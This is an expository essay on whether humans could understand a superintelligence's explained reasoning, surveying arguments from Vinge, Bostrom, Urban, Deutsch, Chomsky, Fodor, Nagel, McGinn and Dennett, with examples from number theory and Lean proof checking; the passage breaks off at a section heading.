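# Whether humans could follow superintelligent reasoning once it is explained

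## What the comparison with dogs leaves open

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Philosophers, mathematicians and AI researchers disagree about whether people could follow its reasoning if it produced a proof, a scientific theory or a plan for an economy and then answered every question about it. Some think people would eventually understand. Others think part of the reasoning would remain beyond them however good the teacher, or that this matters less than it seems because people could check the result anyway. The disagreement matters in practice because people who cannot follow a machine's reasons need some other basis for accepting or refusing its advice.

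Pessimists often start from animals. In steps, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. No number of dogs, given any amount of time, could invent calculus.
2. A superintelligence might stand to humans as humans stand to dogs.
3. So a superintelligence might find things that no number of humans could find.
4. So some of its thinking would stay out of human reach, even if it explained itself.

The conclusion does not follow. A dog can neither invent calculus nor learn it from a teacher. Humans are in a different position: almost nobody could have invented calculus, yet students who could never have invented it learn it every year. Among humans, being unable to find an idea is poor evidence of being unable to follow it. So the argument works only if the dog's failure to *learn* carries over to humans along with its failure to invent, and facts about invention cannot establish that. (One can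 of course read "as humans stand to dogs" so strongly that it includes the failure to learn. But then the premise already contains the conclusion, and somebody still has to argue for it.)

### Where the comparison comes from

An early version of the comparison comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he distinguished faster minds from better ones by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. Nobody teaches the dog anything in this thought experiment, so it bears only on whether the dog could reach such an insight by itself.

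Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the idea its standard form. Bostrom distinguished a mind that works faster than a human one, a large collection of minds working together, and a quality superintelligence, which is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He admitted that the last notion is murky and used animals to explain it. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do. Chimpanzees and dolphins fall far short of people even after intense training, while small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of the distinctively human abilities in full. Bostrom concluded that specific features of the human brain account for much of the gap, and that a quality superintelligence would exceed humans by at least as much as humans exceed those animals.

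Most of what Bostrom then claimed concerns solving problems. He thought it likely that a superintelligence could solve some problems that no collective of unaided humans could, however large. He added that such problems might call for new frameworks too deep or complicated for present-day people "to discover or use effectively". Only that phrase goes beyond problem solving. Using a framework is closer to learning than to inventing, so the phrase bears on whether people could follow reasoning once it is explained. But he offered the idea as a possibility and supported it with little besides the trained chimpanzees.

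Tim Urban drew the stronger conclusion in an essay on his blog Wait But Why (2015). He pictured biological intelligence as a staircase, with ants near the bottom, then chimpanzees, then humans, and placed a machine two steps above humans. He argued that a chimpanzee cannot build a skyscraper or even grasp that anyone built it, and sees anything so large as part of nature. Likewise, he wrote, people would never comprehend what the machine could do, "even if the machine tried to explain it to us". In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he said only that people might not be able to understand what such a machine did.

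Urban counts steps from the chimpanzee to the human, which assumes that minds lie on a single line. Kevin Kelly argued on his blog, The Technium, that no such ladder exists. He said nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla correctly, because no single measure covers the different ways they think. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects treating intelligence as one linear quantity. This is a good objection to the staircase, which makes the gap above humans look as if someone had measured it. It is a weaker objection to the conclusion, because a machine might surpass people in only one kind of thinking, and that might be the kind they could not follow.

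A bigger difficulty with the comparison seems to be that the chimpanzee has no idea there was a building problem, whereas a person facing a superintelligence would often know exactly what problem it had solved, and might have posed it.

A dog cannot follow a calculus lesson because the lesson consists of sentences and symbols, and, as Bostrom notes, animals lack complex structured language and have very limited abstract reasoning. Dogs may also lack the capacities that mathematics builds on. UC San Diego (2017) reported that the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez disputes the common view that humans share an evolved capacity for number and arithmetic with other species. *What Is the Nature of Your Intelligence?*, in the student newspaper The Amherst Student, says that a dog would understand logic no better after years of teaching by the smartest humans. That is surely right, but unlike a human,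 a dog cannot ask what a word means.

An optimist can say that following superintelligent reasoning requires only language and abstract thought, which humans already have. The pessimist's best reply also comes from Bostrom, who suggests that further mental modules could bring an advantage as great as language did. A creature without those modules would not know which abilities it lacked.

Bostrom's second illustration suits the question better than any animal does, because it involves people with full command of language. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise simple tunes, though they function normally in most other ways. With lessons, they can learn what a melody is, read a score and confirm with an electronic tuner that a singer hit the right note, but the tune may still mean nothing to them. It is unclear how much this proves, since amusia looks more like a gap in perception than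 in reasoning, and nobody has shown that there are similar blind spots in mathematics or strategy.

### Four abilities and one theorem

"Following" a piece of reasoning can mean several things, and the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, familiar from school mathematics, is enough to illustrate the differences. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so every finite list of primes is missing at least one.

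*Generating* the proof means producing it oneself. Few of the people who meet it at school could have done so.

*Verifying* a result means establishing that it is correct, with or without understanding why. A pupil can do this by agreeing to each line of the argument in turn.

*Understanding* also requires seeing why the result holds, well enough to explain it, adapt it and notice where it would break. A pupil who has only verified the proof may wrongly believe that the product plus 1 is always prime. For example, multiplying the primes from 2 to 13 and adding 1 gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509. Someone who understands the proof can see that this doesn't undermine it, because the proof only needs a prime factor from outside the list, and 59 is one.

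That person can also adapt the trick to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do. They multiply any finite list of such primes together, multiply by 4 and subtract 1. The result also leaves remainder 3, so its prime factors cannot all leave remainder 1, because multiplying numbers that leave remainder 1 gives another number that does. It therefore has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3, and no prime on the list divides it, so the list was incomplete. Understanding the trick also includes knowing where it fails and why. Adding 1 instead of subtracting it does not give a similar proof for primes that leave remainder 1. If the list contains only 5, the result is 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, which is 3 × 7, and both factors leave remainder 3. There are infinitely many primes that leave remainder 1 too, but the proof takes another idea.

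The last ability is *seeing how anyone came to think of it*. The proof multiplies the listed primes and adds 1 to get a number that none of them divides. They all divide the product, so none of them divides the next number. A reader can understand the finished proof without ever working out how someone thought of this step. So people may still be able to understand a machine's idea that seems to have "come from nowhere".

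Dogs can perform well without these abilities. The mathematician Tim Pennings threw balls into Lake Michigan for his dog Elvis, who had to choose how far to run along the beach before swimming. ABC News, in *Mathematician's Dog Knows Calculus*, described this as a standard calculus problem, in which the shortest route is not the quickest because swimming is slower than running. If the dog runs at speed *r* and swims at speed *s*, and the ball floats a distance *x* from the shore, the quickest route enters the water at a distance *x*/√((*r*/*s*)² − 1) short of the point opposite the ball. Elvis behaved as if he had solved this problem, but Albany Area Math Circle (2009) pointed out that he neither knows calculus nor does the calculations. He could not follow a derivation of the good answers he finds.

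Verification can also happen without understanding. *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), a playful message to a mailing list, proposes training twenty poodles to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that can in principle run any program. The dogs see coloured lights as input and push a paw to give the output. Their brains are then uploaded to an enormous computer, where the majority's answer counts and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual shock. Running a genius's program, the uploaded dogs would together perform feats of genius, though none of them would understand what was going on. They could equally well run a program that checks proofs, and so verify the theorem about primes without any dog knowing what a prime is.

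### Formal proof and Lean

Mathematicians now rely on programs that check proofs. An ordinary proof is written in prose, with many small gaps that a trained reader fills in. In a formal proof, every definition is explicit and every line must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a computer can check each step. Lean, which dates from 2013, is a programming language and proof assistant for writing and checking such proofs. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean reduces the need for repeated checking by hand, and includes a picture of a Lean proof of the theorem above, that the primes never run out. A core program, the kernel, does the final check. Lean's website describes one project in which AI systems write and review the mathematics, humans direct the work, and the kernel checks the proofs.

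The kernel verifies that a conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms, but not that the formal conclusion is the one people had in mind. A person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) formally states the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes, without proving it. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), OpenAI fully formalized in Lean its solution to the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

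Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because people can verify a formal proof one step at a time. Bostrom suggested that the problems beyond humans might be those with so many interdependent parts that nobody can verify the steps individually, and he mentioned strategy and some kinds of art.

### Which humans

The claim that humans could follow superintelligent reasoning is ambiguous. It may mean that *some humans* could follow it, perhaps after ten years of specialist training. It may mean that *most humans* could, given decent teaching. Or it may mean that *humans collectively* could, with each person understanding a part and nobody understanding the whole. The same claim about dogs doesn't have this ambiguity, because every dog fails. Bostrom gives building a space shuttle as an example of a job that divides well among engineers, and one can imagine a community understanding a very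 long argument in the same way.

These readings have different consequences. If a few specialists can follow a superintelligence, everyone else must take their word for it, roughly as the public already does with advanced physics. If only the community as a whole can follow, even the specialists must take one another's word, and somebody has to check that the parts fit together, which is hardest when the parts depend closely on one another. When Urban writes that "we" would never comprehend the machine, he must mean that all three readings fail, and an argument that the average person couldn't follow it does not show that.

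### Three views

The physicist David Deutsch holds that humans can understand anything that anyone can explain. The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky hold that human minds have fixed limits, so some truths may be beyond them. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute leans toward this view, and compares people to a dog that cannot understand that its food can is made from processed rock. A third group would accept checking in place of understanding, because people who can establish that a result is correct can act on it even if they don't see why it holds.

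Deutsch's side thinks that minds crossed a threshold between dogs and humans that they need to cross only once, while McGinn's thinks that a similar step could happen again. The two sides also tend to mean different things by "could", since humans could follow an explanation that takes ten thousand years to absorb in principle, but not in practice. People who would settle for checking the reasoning rather than following it do not need to take a side on dogs. Their difficulty is that nobody has built a kernel to check plans, forecasts and political judgements.

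## The view that humans can understand anything that can be explained

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, has made the fullest case that dogs and humans differ in kind while humans and a superintelligence do not. He set it out in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), partly in reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who warns that science may stop at the limits of what human brains can grasp. Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite* quotes Rees comparing people with a monkey that knows nothing of Darwinism or meteorology, and guessing that efforts to understand very complex systems, such as our own brains, might fail first. Deutsch answered that this "cannot be so", drawing much of his argument from the theory of computation.

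### From universal computers to universal explainers

Unlike an adding machine, which can only add, a universal computer can run any program. Alan Turing described such a machine in the 1930s, and it is the one Bostrom's poodles were to imitate. A laptop is slower than a supercomputer and stores less, but with enough extra storage and time it could run all the same programs. Computer scientists generally accept a broader claim, the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out by following fixed rules.

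Deutsch applies this to minds in *Surviving the Cosmos*, an interview with Sam Harris (2016). He argued that explanations are a form of information, and that physical objects can process information only by Turing computation. Human brains can do that kind of computation, so they are universal too. A human brain with the right program, enough memory and enough time could therefore do whatever a stronger mind does when it understands something.

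Deutsch also responded to Bostrom's idea of additional mental modules. In *David Deutsch*, a January 2022 podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he said that any such module is just another piece of brain, which affects the rest through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed the same signals and adjusted the same chemicals could replace it, so a person born without the module could gain its powers from the device.

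That leaves memory and speed, and Deutsch thinks tools can supply both. People have extended their memories with writing for thousands of years, and he likes to quote Einstein's remark that he was cleverer with his pencil than without it. If an alien's explanation took up a terabyte and a human brain held only 100 gigabytes (a figure he offered loosely), Deutsch thinks people could in principle enlarge their brains to fit it.

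A chimpanzee's brain is also a computer, yet a chimpanzee cannot learn quantum theory. To explain the difference, Deutsch relies on what he calls the jump to universality. *Book Review*, a long summary of his book, explains the idea through number systems. The ancient Greek system had a largest number that it could express. Tallies and Roman numerals can go on forever, but big numbers become very clumsy to write. With ten digits and a rule about place, one can write any whole number. A modest change in the rules produced a system with unlimited reach. Such systems also need to correct errors, or small mistakes would pile up. Spoken language does this by building every word from a small set of sounds, so a listener can recognize a word even when the speaker has a thick accent.

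Deutsch believes that the ability to create explanations made a similar jump in humans. People explain things by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and this method isn't tied to any subject. He thinks apes don't do this, and cites studies by the psychologist Richard Byrne which suggest that apes can copy complicated ways of using tools without knowing what each action is for. In his view, humans are universal explainers, beings that can understand anything that anyone can explain, and a true artificial intelligence would be another. *Book Review* quotes a passage in which he says that such an intelligence would never have "concepts or arguments that humans are inherently incapable of understanding".

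Deutsch also has an unusual account of learning, in which learning an idea and inventing one use the same ability, which humans first evolved for learning from one another. A student can leave a lecture with the main idea yet be unable to repeat a single sentence of it. According to Deutsch, the student guessed at what the lecturer meant and corrected the guesses, rather than copying the idea. This account would explain why the dog can neither learn calculus nor invent it. It would also mean that anyone who can follow a school lesson already has the ability that a superintelligence would use, though perhaps with much less knowledge.

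### Language, paper and other people

One can accept much of this optimism without accepting Deutsch's theory of minds. Language lets people build new concepts out of old ones with no obvious limit. Someone who knows what a rate of change is can form the idea of the rate at which that rate changes, and then repeat the step. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes how analogies build on each other in the same way. Newton explained how planets orbit the sun by imagining a cannonball shot from a mountain top. Centuries later, Ernest Rutherford could use the planets to explain the atom because people by then found orbits easy to imagine.

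Tools extend what people can understand. Nobody can model the climate in their head, but climate scientists do it with equations and computers. Probably no single physicist understands everything that went into discovering the Higgs boson, though the physicists involved understand it between them. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, could never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since. Boudry and colleagues also compare animals to adding machines and humans to universal computers, much as Deutsch does, but only as a possibility worth considering. Their main conclusion is that anyone who declares a problem closed to humans bears the burden of proving that no combination of tools, including future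 ones, would help.

This demand is reasonable, but tools help more with finding a correct theory than with grasping it. Boudry and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, using the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. Mathematicians can prove that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, but they cannot picture it as they picture a cube. Boudry and colleagues accept that scientists may one day find and use some theories that nobody can grasp.

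Quantum mechanics may already be a partial case of a theory that people can use but not understand. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that physicists accept it because it works, and that most cannot make sense of it. Deutsch says that he can, by supposing that every possible outcome happens in some universe. Boudry and colleagues describe understanding that comes gradually. Beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results. Experts often know roughly what answer to expect before they calculate, and can feel that a conclusion is wrong before they can say why. This intuition is a good part of what understanding means here, and experts gain it by first spending years following rules they do not understand. Boudry and colleagues suspect that if there is a limit, it will feel like a swamp, where each step takes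 more effort than the last, rather than a wall.

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) grants that technology and culture have enormously increased the abilities humans started with, but doubts that they have added any wholly new ones. The successes that optimists cite cannot settle this, because nobody can list the ideas that humans have failed to conceive. Wolpert also notes that all human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, as human language does, and he suspects that this reflects a human limitation. That limitation may keep humans from understanding some of reality. But a superintelligence running on digital computers would also work with finite strings of symbols, so this particular limitation would not put its reasoning out of human reach.

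### Following the rules without understanding

Limited memory is a problem for Deutsch's argument from computer science. A universal machine, strictly speaking, has unlimited memory and time. Brains and real computers have neither, and for every real computer some programs are too large to fit in its memory. Deutsch replies that people can add memory whenever they need it. But storing an idea in a notebook is different from having it in mind. Einstein's pencil made him cleverer because he read what he had written and reasoned further with it. If an argument fills ten thousand notebooks and its reader can keep only a few pages in mind at once, the reader and the notebooks together may contain the whole argument without anyone understanding it.

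Implants that enlarged the mind itself would avoid this problem, but they would change the learner. A woman who added a terabyte to her brain might understand the machine's theory and still be unable to explain it to someone with the mind she had before. Her success would show that an altered human could follow the machine, but that would be little help to people who have to decide now whether to take its advice.

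Harris objected that machines thinking a million times faster than people would do about 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch answered that the machines would be one year ahead before they were 20,000 years ahead, and that people could use the same technology to keep up. Harris asked what would happen if superhuman AI were easier to build than a link between computers and brains, which Deutsch found a bit implausible. So far, AI has advanced much faster than brain implants.

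A bigger problem is that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. Imagine giving a five-year-old some black and white counters and one rule: look at two counters, put down a white one if both are black, and otherwise put down a black one. This is an operation of Boolean logic, the logic of true and false that computers run on, and engineers can build any logic circuit out of it. If black means 1 and white means 0, using the rule five times adds two one-digit binary numbers:

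| Step | Counters the child looks at | Result if both starting counters are black |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two starting counters | White |
| 2 | The first starting counter and the result of step 1 | Black |
| 3 | The second starting counter and the result of step 1 | Black |
| 4 | The results of steps 2 and 3 | White (the units digit, 0) |
| 5 | The result of step 1, used twice | Black (the digit to carry, 1) |

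The child has worked out that 1 + 1 is 10 in binary, which is 2, without knowing that the counters stand for numbers. With enough counters and a very long list of instructions, the child could carry out the calculations that physicists use to predict how a semiconductor behaves, and no single step would be too hard. But the child could not say what any step was for or adapt the procedure to a new problem. If a line of the instructions went missing, the child could not work out what it was and might not even notice.

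A five-year-old with counters is universal in Turing's sense, as Bostrom's poodles were. This kind of universality can't be enough for understanding, because then the child and the poodles would understand everything.

Deutsch distinguishes between the hardware, which can run any program, and the program a mind is actually running, and he says understanding depends on the program. To understand something new, a mind must be able to get the new program from the one it already has, with a teacher's help. His own remarks about chimpanzees show that this can fail. He told Harris that a chimpanzee's brain could probably hold the knowledge needed to learn language and to think as people do, but that nothing short of surgery on its neurons could put it there. Humans might be in the same position with a superintelligence, with brains that could in principle run its thoughts but no way of acquiring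 them from an explanation.

### The premise that carries the weight

Deutsch therefore needs a further premise, that human minds as they are can reach every possible explanation by learning. The admiring essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* says that this "falls out of the Church-Turing Thesis", but it doesn't follow, because the thesis covers only which calculations a machine can do when given the program. A person trying to understand a new theory has to come up with the program, or at least rebuild it from hints. Deutsch is more careful in his book. He allows that there might be several levels of universality on the way to a universal explainer, though he knows of no plausible argument for them, and he only "tentatively" assumes that the abilities come together.

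The number systems give this premise some support, though less than they seem to. Ten digits and a rule about place value can represent every whole number, but fractions require a decimal point or a fraction bar, and even then no finite string of digits gives the square root of 2 exactly. A system can be universal for one kind of thing and miss another kind entirely. This isn't a problem for computation, because mathematicians have defined exactly which functions a Turing machine can compute. But nobody has defined the set of all possible explanations, so nobody can prove that human minds can understand all of them.

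Deutsch also argues, without relying on computers, that a realm only superhumans could explain would be no better than the realm of the Greek gods, since people could use it to excuse any failure to understand. This is sound advice to scientists, but it seems weak as an argument that no such realm exists. No dog can understand calculus, yet calculus is not supernatural. Deutsch would say that dogs are a different case because they cannot explain anything, but he would then be relying again on the premise that explaining is an ability one has completely or not at all.

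### Adults who cannot total a deposit slip

Patel challenged that premise by telling Deutsch that between 21 and 24 percent of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey. People at this level, he said, cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. If they could not, the theory of universal explainers seemed to be false.

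Deutsch answered that brain damage does prevent some people from doing such tasks, but that a problem affecting 24 percent of adults was "definitely" one of software. He did not mean that they could fix it simply by deciding to, since a person's existing ideas may not be ready for the new ones. He gave the example of Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. By contrast, some of Deutsch's own relatives, who were forced to migrate a few generations ago, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He thought that adults who cannot read a driving licence live, in effect, in a different culture, and that with enough reason to, they could learn the neighbouring culture, including quantum computing.

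Patel disagreed. He asked why people would choose worse-paid jobs and lower test scores, and pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that the correlation might come from something nobody has measured, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, which might depend on the child's appearance. He offered no evidence for this, and only wanted to show that the twin studies allow other explanations.

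Neither the twin studies nor the migrants quite settle the matter. Twin studies examine why people differ, and provide little evidence about the most that any one person could learn with twenty years of patient teaching. The migrants are not very good evidence either, because nearly every child learns a language, while hardly anyone learns quantum computing. Deutsch could give up the claim about all healthy adults and defend only the claim that some humans can understand anything. But that would greatly weaken his position, because if some people with healthy brains can explain many things but not everything, then the ability comes in degrees after all, and there might be degrees above the best human.

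### Whether any observation could count against it

Patel asked what could falsify the related claim that all interesting problems are soluble. Deutsch replied that this is a philosophical theory and that no experiment could prove it wrong. The same seems to be true of the claim that humans are universal explainers. When Harris imagined a world of billions of people, none of whom could begin to understand Turing's work, Deutsch said that something like it had already happened, since for nearly all of human history people had the ability but their culture stopped them from using it. Any failure to understand might be due to a lack of time, memory, background or motivation, and no list of failures rules all of these out.

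Machines might not provide a test of this view either. In September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Deutsch whether a future model would show general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch answered, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. But if physicists then studied the model's account for fifty years and still didn't understand it, Deutsch could say that they needed longer, or that the model had not really explained anything.

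Some evidence could still make the view more or less likely. Evidence that apes form simple explanations of their own would count against the claim that the ability arrives all at once. Deutsch could answer this too, by attributing the behaviour to inborn programming. When Patel described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle to open the door, which looks like having a theory and testing it, Deutsch put it down to very sophisticated inborn programming. His view would gain support if the physicists in the example slowly made sense of parts of the account. If able and determined people made no progress at all, even with every tool available and a machine that answered all their questions, that would count against his view but not refute it.

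### What survives if universality holds only in principle

The argument from computation does defeat one kind of pessimism, because humans with enough paper and time could reproduce any kind of calculation that a superintelligence built from ordinary computers could carry out. Wolpert describes an endless hierarchy of increasingly powerful machines, each with an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers questions that machines at lower levels can never settle, such as whether a given program will ever stop. No creature at one level could match those above it. But nobody knows how to build an oracle, and if Deutsch is right about physics, nobody ever will, so the superintelligence and the humans learning from it would be at the same level.

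A defender can also fairly ask pessimists what exactly human minds would lack. Deutsch told Patel that anyone who calls something impossible needs to explain why, as mathematicians can for problems that no procedure can decide. He added that even this limit matters less than people expect. If the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still name it and study its properties, so they would keep their understanding even though they lost some predictions.

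The view covers only what somebody can explain. In a mostly favourable review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Barnum (2012) called Deutsch's conclusions "often sweeping" and thought that he might overrate explanation compared with other uses of reason. A machine might forecast wars or choose investments very well because of billions of small adjustments that neither people nor the machine could turn into an explanation. Even if humans are universal explainers, they would then have no explanation to follow.

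If a machine can explain its reasoning but people don't understand the first explanation, a defender of this view may reasonably conclude that they need a better explanation and more time. In a pandemic, though, people may need a plan sooner than that.

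## The view that some reasoning would stay beyond us however well it is explained

On the pessimistic view, some subjects would stay beyond us however well they were taught and however long we studied them, because of the way human minds form ideas. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, traced this view to the seventeenth century. Newton's law of gravity implied that one body could act on another across empty space, which Newton himself thought absurd. Locke found it inconceivable but accepted it anyway, and concluded that people would never really know how matter works. The philosopher Owen Flanagan, who disliked the modern version of the view, nicknamed it the "new mysterianism".

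### Rats and prime numbers

Chomsky has long divided open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which are beyond them. The genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also stop it from growing wings, and an animal whose genes imposed no constraints would be a shapeless blob. Chomsky expects minds to work the same way, so the inborn structure that makes some ideas easy for people must put others out of reach. He calls this a truism for anyone who thinks humans are part of nature. He adds that a "differently structured intelligence" might find human mysteries simple and wonder why people could not solve them.

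Chomsky's example is a rat in a maze built on prime numbers. The rat might have to turn right at every prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth, seventh, eleventh and so on) and left at the others. Chomsky says that rats cannot learn this however much training they get, because they lack the concept of a prime number. He cites no experiment, though few people would expect a rat to succeed.

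The rat example has the same drawback as the dog in the calculus lesson, because nobody can tell a rat the rule. Many people would also get lost in this maze without a hint, but anyone who can divide small numbers can get through it once told the rule.

The argument from biology is stronger but inconclusive. Human minds surely have limits of some kind, but it does not follow that some true theory is beyond human understanding, or that a superintelligence would rely on such a theory. People also use tools to get around some biological limits. They cannot grow wings but they build aeroplanes, and Chomsky grants that instruments sometimes let people match the navigation of ants and bees.

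Deutsch thinks that progress in explanation has no bound. Chomsky objects that something can be infinite and still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek, and there are infinitely many whole numbers, but none of them is √2. The logic is right, but the examples don't suit his case very well, because in both a teacher can get someone from the smaller system to the larger one. English speakers can learn Greek, and mathematicians can construct √2 from whole numbers (roughly, as the dividing line between the positive fractions whose squares are below 2 and those whose squares are above it).

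### Concepts that nobody can acquire

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor called such limits epistemic boundedness and pointed out that everybody accepts that spiders have them. He argued that people can consider a hypothesis only if they have, or can acquire, the concepts it uses. Every account he knew of how minds acquire concepts begins with some inborn equipment, which allows some concepts and rules out others. Humans will therefore never consider a true theory that needs a concept they cannot acquire.

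The short paper *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds several limits to Fodor's list. A teacher would remove some of these limits.

A mind might have the right concepts but be unable to combine them, or it might never think of the right hypothesis. Anyone who knows the hypothesis can solve the second problem by stating it. A missing concept is harder to supply, because the teacher has to build it from concepts the pupil already has.

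Fodor's theory, which underlies this view, holds that people never acquire new concepts by learning a language, since all their concepts are innate. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, Daniel Dennett (1991) mocked the theory by saying that Aristotle must then have had the concept of an aeroplane and just never got around to using it. The example also raises a difficulty for pessimists, because if evolution somehow gave Aristotle the concepts of aeroplane and electron, it is hard to say why it would have left out the ones a superintelligence needs.

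Other critics reply that people borrow concepts from experts and instruments. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still have thoughts about elms, by using "elm" to mean whatever botanists mean by it. This reply may well defeat Fodor's claim about which thoughts people can have, but it does less to show that people would understand those thoughts. A person who uses a machine's word to mean "whatever the machine means" can repeat its theory perfectly without understanding any of it.

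### People who stay nine years old

Thomas Nagel's example in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) is better than the rat because it involves creatures who can talk. He observes that people whose mental age stays at nine cannot understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem, then imagines a whole species like that. They would ask questions and know a good deal about the world. If no cleverer beings existed, relativity would still be true, but nobody could grasp it. A philosopher among them who suspected that some truths lay beyond them all would be right, and Nagel thinks humans are probably in the same position.

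The example shows that language does not guarantee access to every theory. It doesn't show how likely humans are to be in this position, and Nagel stipulates that his people cannot learn more. He was arguing against the view that whatever exists must be something "we" could possibly conceive of. *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009) finds his argument unconvincing and offers a different argument against that view. Part of the problem is who counts as "we". Nagel excludes people with a permanent mental age of nine, though they are human, and it is unclear whether people with surgically enlarged brains would count.

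### McGinn's argument about consciousness

Nagel argued that there could be truths beyond human reach. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), claimed to have found one. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to" an understanding of it. A mind can be closed to one theory and open to others, and the theory is no less true for that. "Total cognitive openness is not guaranteed for human beings," he wrote. His example is the theory that explains how the brain produces consciousness, and he argues for it roughly as follows:

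1. Brains produce consciousness, and nature contains no miracles, so some natural property of the brain explains it. Call this property P.
2. People could try to reach P by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining experience reveals what a pain is like, but never how the pain depends on the brain.
4. The senses present the brain as an object in space. No spatial property, however exotic, would make it clear why the brain is conscious.
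5. Scientists also infer things they cannot see, but only to explain what they do see. Nobody needs consciousness to explain the physical events in a brain, so nobody needs P either, and inference will not lead to it.
6. So people cannot form a concept of P, although P may be quite ordinary.

Step 5 looks like the weakest, because neuroscientists ask volunteers what they experienced and compare the answers with brain scans, so consciousness is already part of what they are trying to explain. Step 4 depends on McGinn's confidence that no discovery about the brain would ever satisfy anyone. He supports it mainly by inviting readers to imagine a discovery that would, expecting them to fail.

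More importantly for superintelligence, McGinn considers introspection, observation and inference, but doesn't seriously consider being told. He comes closest when he imagines receiving P "on a plate, as a gift from God". He thinks people would then stop finding consciousness mysterious, but he regards the gift as impossible. He is probably thinking of something like Locke's comparison, which he mentions, to trying to cure a blind man by talking to him.

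However, he suggests that a mind might solve the problem easily if it formed all its concepts the way humans seem to form mathematical ones, without drawing on the senses or introspection. Since humans can already form mathematical concepts, a machine might be able to teach them the theory as pure mathematics. But they might learn all the equations and still not understand why anything the equations describe should involve pain.

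McGinn does not think greater intelligence would help by itself, because people with much larger frontal lobes would be just as stuck if they still formed their concepts through perception and introspection. A superintelligence that learned about the world in the same ways would be stuck too, so it would have no explanation that humans could fail to follow. Closure would separate the machine from humans only if the machine formed concepts differently, and it might not need to be cleverer than people overall to do that. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes the compatible point that every intelligent system finds some tasks easy and others nearly impossible because of its structure and history.

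Fodor reviewed McGinn's book in the London Review of Books' *Too hard for our kind of mind*, and was less sympathetic than one might expect from a believer in boundedness. He asked what the difference is between having no explanation of consciousness and having one that only God can understand. With a machine in place of God, there would be a difference that people could observe. A machine with the true theory could say in advance which patients under anaesthetic were still conscious, and doctors could compare its answers with what the patients remembered. (Patients forget things, so this would be an imperfect test.)

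### Understanding the question but not the answer

Dennett accepts that some phenomena might forever defy human understanding, but he rejects the evidence offered for this. McGinn points out that monkeys cannot grasp the concept of an electron. Dennett replies that monkeys do not understand questions about electrons either: "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." He challenges McGinn to name a real creature that definitely understands a question and definitely cannot understand the answer.

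McGinn's paper contains two possible examples of a mind that can grasp a problem but not its solution. The first is children, who often appreciate a problem before they can understand its solution, but they can outgrow this limit. The second is a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It would see that gases behave in regular ways and wonder why, but could never think of atoms. However, this mind is imaginary, and Dennett asked for a real example.

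Nagel's example of nine-year-olds suggests a better answer. Some adults with intellectual disabilities can ask why the moon does not fall down, but probably no amount of teaching would enable all of them to understand Newton's mechanics. Dennett could reply that nobody has proved this, but hardly any example could meet that standard, since someone can always propose another year of lessons.

Another of Dennett's arguments is aimed at Chomsky and Fodor, who both hold that people can parse infinitely many sentences of their language, and so presumably understand them. Dennett asks why people could not then understand the sentences that state the solution to the problem of consciousness. The weak point is the step from parsing to understanding. Any English speaker can parse "every finite simple group of odd order is cyclic", but someone who has not studied group theory will not know what it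 means. A course in group theory would fix that, but the two sides disagree about whether a course could fix every such case.

### The air conditioner

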